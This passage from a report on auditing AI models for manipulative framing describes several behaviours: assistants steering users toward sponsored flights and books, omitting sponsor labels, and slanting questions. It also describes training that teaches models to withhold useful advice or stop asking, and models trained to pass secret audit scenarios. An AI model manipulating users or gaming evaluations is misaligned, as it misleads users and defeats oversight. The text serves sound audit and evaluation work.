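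A penalty can also train a model to withhold useful advice. Suppose a well-reasoned recommendation raises acceptance from 55% to 65%. If the reference wording contains no recommendation, the 10-point increase counts as a framing effect, and a penalty weight of 2 reduces the score to 0.45. A warning that lowers acceptance to 40% reduces the score to 0.10. The model therefore scores highest when it gives no advice, even if the warning is true and important. To prevent this, the reference wording has to include the same advice, as it does in an audit.

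The model may also stop asking. As in Carroll and colleagues' examples, a strict rule against influence can make inaction the safest policy, and a less cautious assistant may act without permission. The developer should track how often the assistant asks, how often it offers advice or warnings, and how well users understand the choice. If framing effects and comprehension both fall, the training has probably taught the model to be vague.

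### Remedies outside training

Changing the operator's instructions is quick, but the results vary. Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, and its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. In Wu and colleagues' study, most models responded to such instructions as expected, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended sponsored flights more often, sometimes over 90% of the time. An operator therefore has to test new instructions on the model it uses. Removing the sponsor's instructions is safer, though the operator may lose income.

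A separate model could also write the question. It would receive the options and the facts, but not the sponsor's name or any reward for acceptance. This adds cost and delay, and the second model can't mention a fact that the first one left out. The software should enforce the separation, because asking the same model to change roles is unreliable. When users in Maier and colleagues' tests told the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser, the ten open-weight models still recommended the sponsored flight 20.1% of the time, down from 46.9%.

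Fixed templates leave the model less room to slant the question. They suit frequent requests such as payments and deletions, and they make it practical to test the wording on people, since one experiment can cover thousands of later questions. But a flaw in a template affects every user who sees it, and the model can still slant whatever it writes in the blanks. Templates also work poorly for unusual decisions.

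Maier and colleagues' most effective remedy was a short, template-like request from the user for a neutral comparison table. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open-weight models. But the user also told the assistant to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and a similar instruction without the table cut the rate to 2.4%. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the price rule. That rule wouldn't suit a traveller who cares more about the airline, and few users would think to write it.

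Randomising the order of the options takes almost no effort, but it corrects only for position, which mattered much less than persuasive descriptions in the experiment with sponsored books.

Disclosing sponsors is also easy, and users need the information to give informed consent. The software, rather than the model, should add the label, since the models often left it out. In an interview with Yashee for the *Indian Express*, Ryan Liu, one of the Princeton researchers, also called for limits on when and how chatbots may advertise. He noted that an advertisement in a chatbot's reply can begin in the middle of a sentence, where users may not recognise it. But labels made little difference to what people chose in the book experiment, so developers shouldn't expect disclosure to stop steering.

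A sensible combination for the shop would be a tested template for the facts, a separate, labelled recommendation, and no reward for acceptance. The template protects owners while the developer retrains the model.

### Release thresholds

The developer should set the conditions for release before seeing the results. For high-stakes queries, they might be:

- **Text:** raters find no leading query in a random sample of 300. (The true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.)
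- **Wording:** the 90% interval for the framing effect lies entirely within the equivalence margin.
- **Sponsors:** changing the sponsor doesn't change how the assistant describes the options or which one it recommends.
- **Refusal:** saying no takes no more steps than saying yes.

An assistant should have to meet every condition, because good results on routine questions don't make up for a slanted question about deleting a database. If some questions fail, the developer can still release the assistant with human-written templates for those questions.

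Averages can hide harm to a small group. If a model raises acceptance by 50 percentage points among the 2% of users who are easiest to influence, the overall rate rises by only 1 point, which is within a 5-point margin. The audit therefore needs separate tests with conversations in which the user seems dependent, distressed or easily led.

A developer can also get an assistant past a threshold by testing it repeatedly. An assistant whose true framing effect is exactly at the margin has up to a 5% chance of passing an equivalence test by luck. If the developer runs ten separate tests and reports the best, the chance of at least one pass is up to 40%. The audit report should list every attempt, including the failures.

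### Repeat audits

An audit result applies to one combination of model, instructions and interface. The developer should repeat the text check and the swap test whenever any of these changes. Both take little enough effort to run before each release. A new experiment on people is worth running after a major model update, a change to an important template or a clear change in the text scores.

The model behind a product name can change. Maier and colleagues measured a much lower rate of sponsored recommendations for GPT-4o than the original study had implied. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model, although differences between the two tests could also explain the gap. An operator that rents a model should therefore run a small set of test queries on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing itself.

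The measuring method has to stay the same too. Maier and colleagues scored identical replies from the ten open-weight models with three judge models and got sponsored rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. A developer who switched judges between audits could report a 24-point improvement in an unchanged assistant. An early attempt gave a rate of only 4.7% because the judge ran out of space before giving its answers. Auditors should store every reply so that they can score old and new replies with the same judge. They should also keep some test scenarios secret, or the developer may end up training the model to pass them.

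### Who should conduct the audits

The developer has to do part of the audit, because only it can compare the model before and after training. Williams and colleagues point out that outsiders also can't check a model's replies to the inputs it was trained on, where targeted manipulation is most likely to appear. But the developer benefits if the model passes, so an outside auditor should select the final scenarios and decide which results to publish. The auditor should have access to the logs, the instructions and the record of failed attempts.

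An operator, such as a shop or travel site, needs its own audit because a model that passes with the developer's instructions may steer users when the operator adds a sponsor. Wu and colleagues argue that websites, as well as model developers, should be accountable for how their chatbots behave. Small operators that can't afford an experiment with thousands of people could use templates the developer has already tested and pay an auditor to check only their changes.
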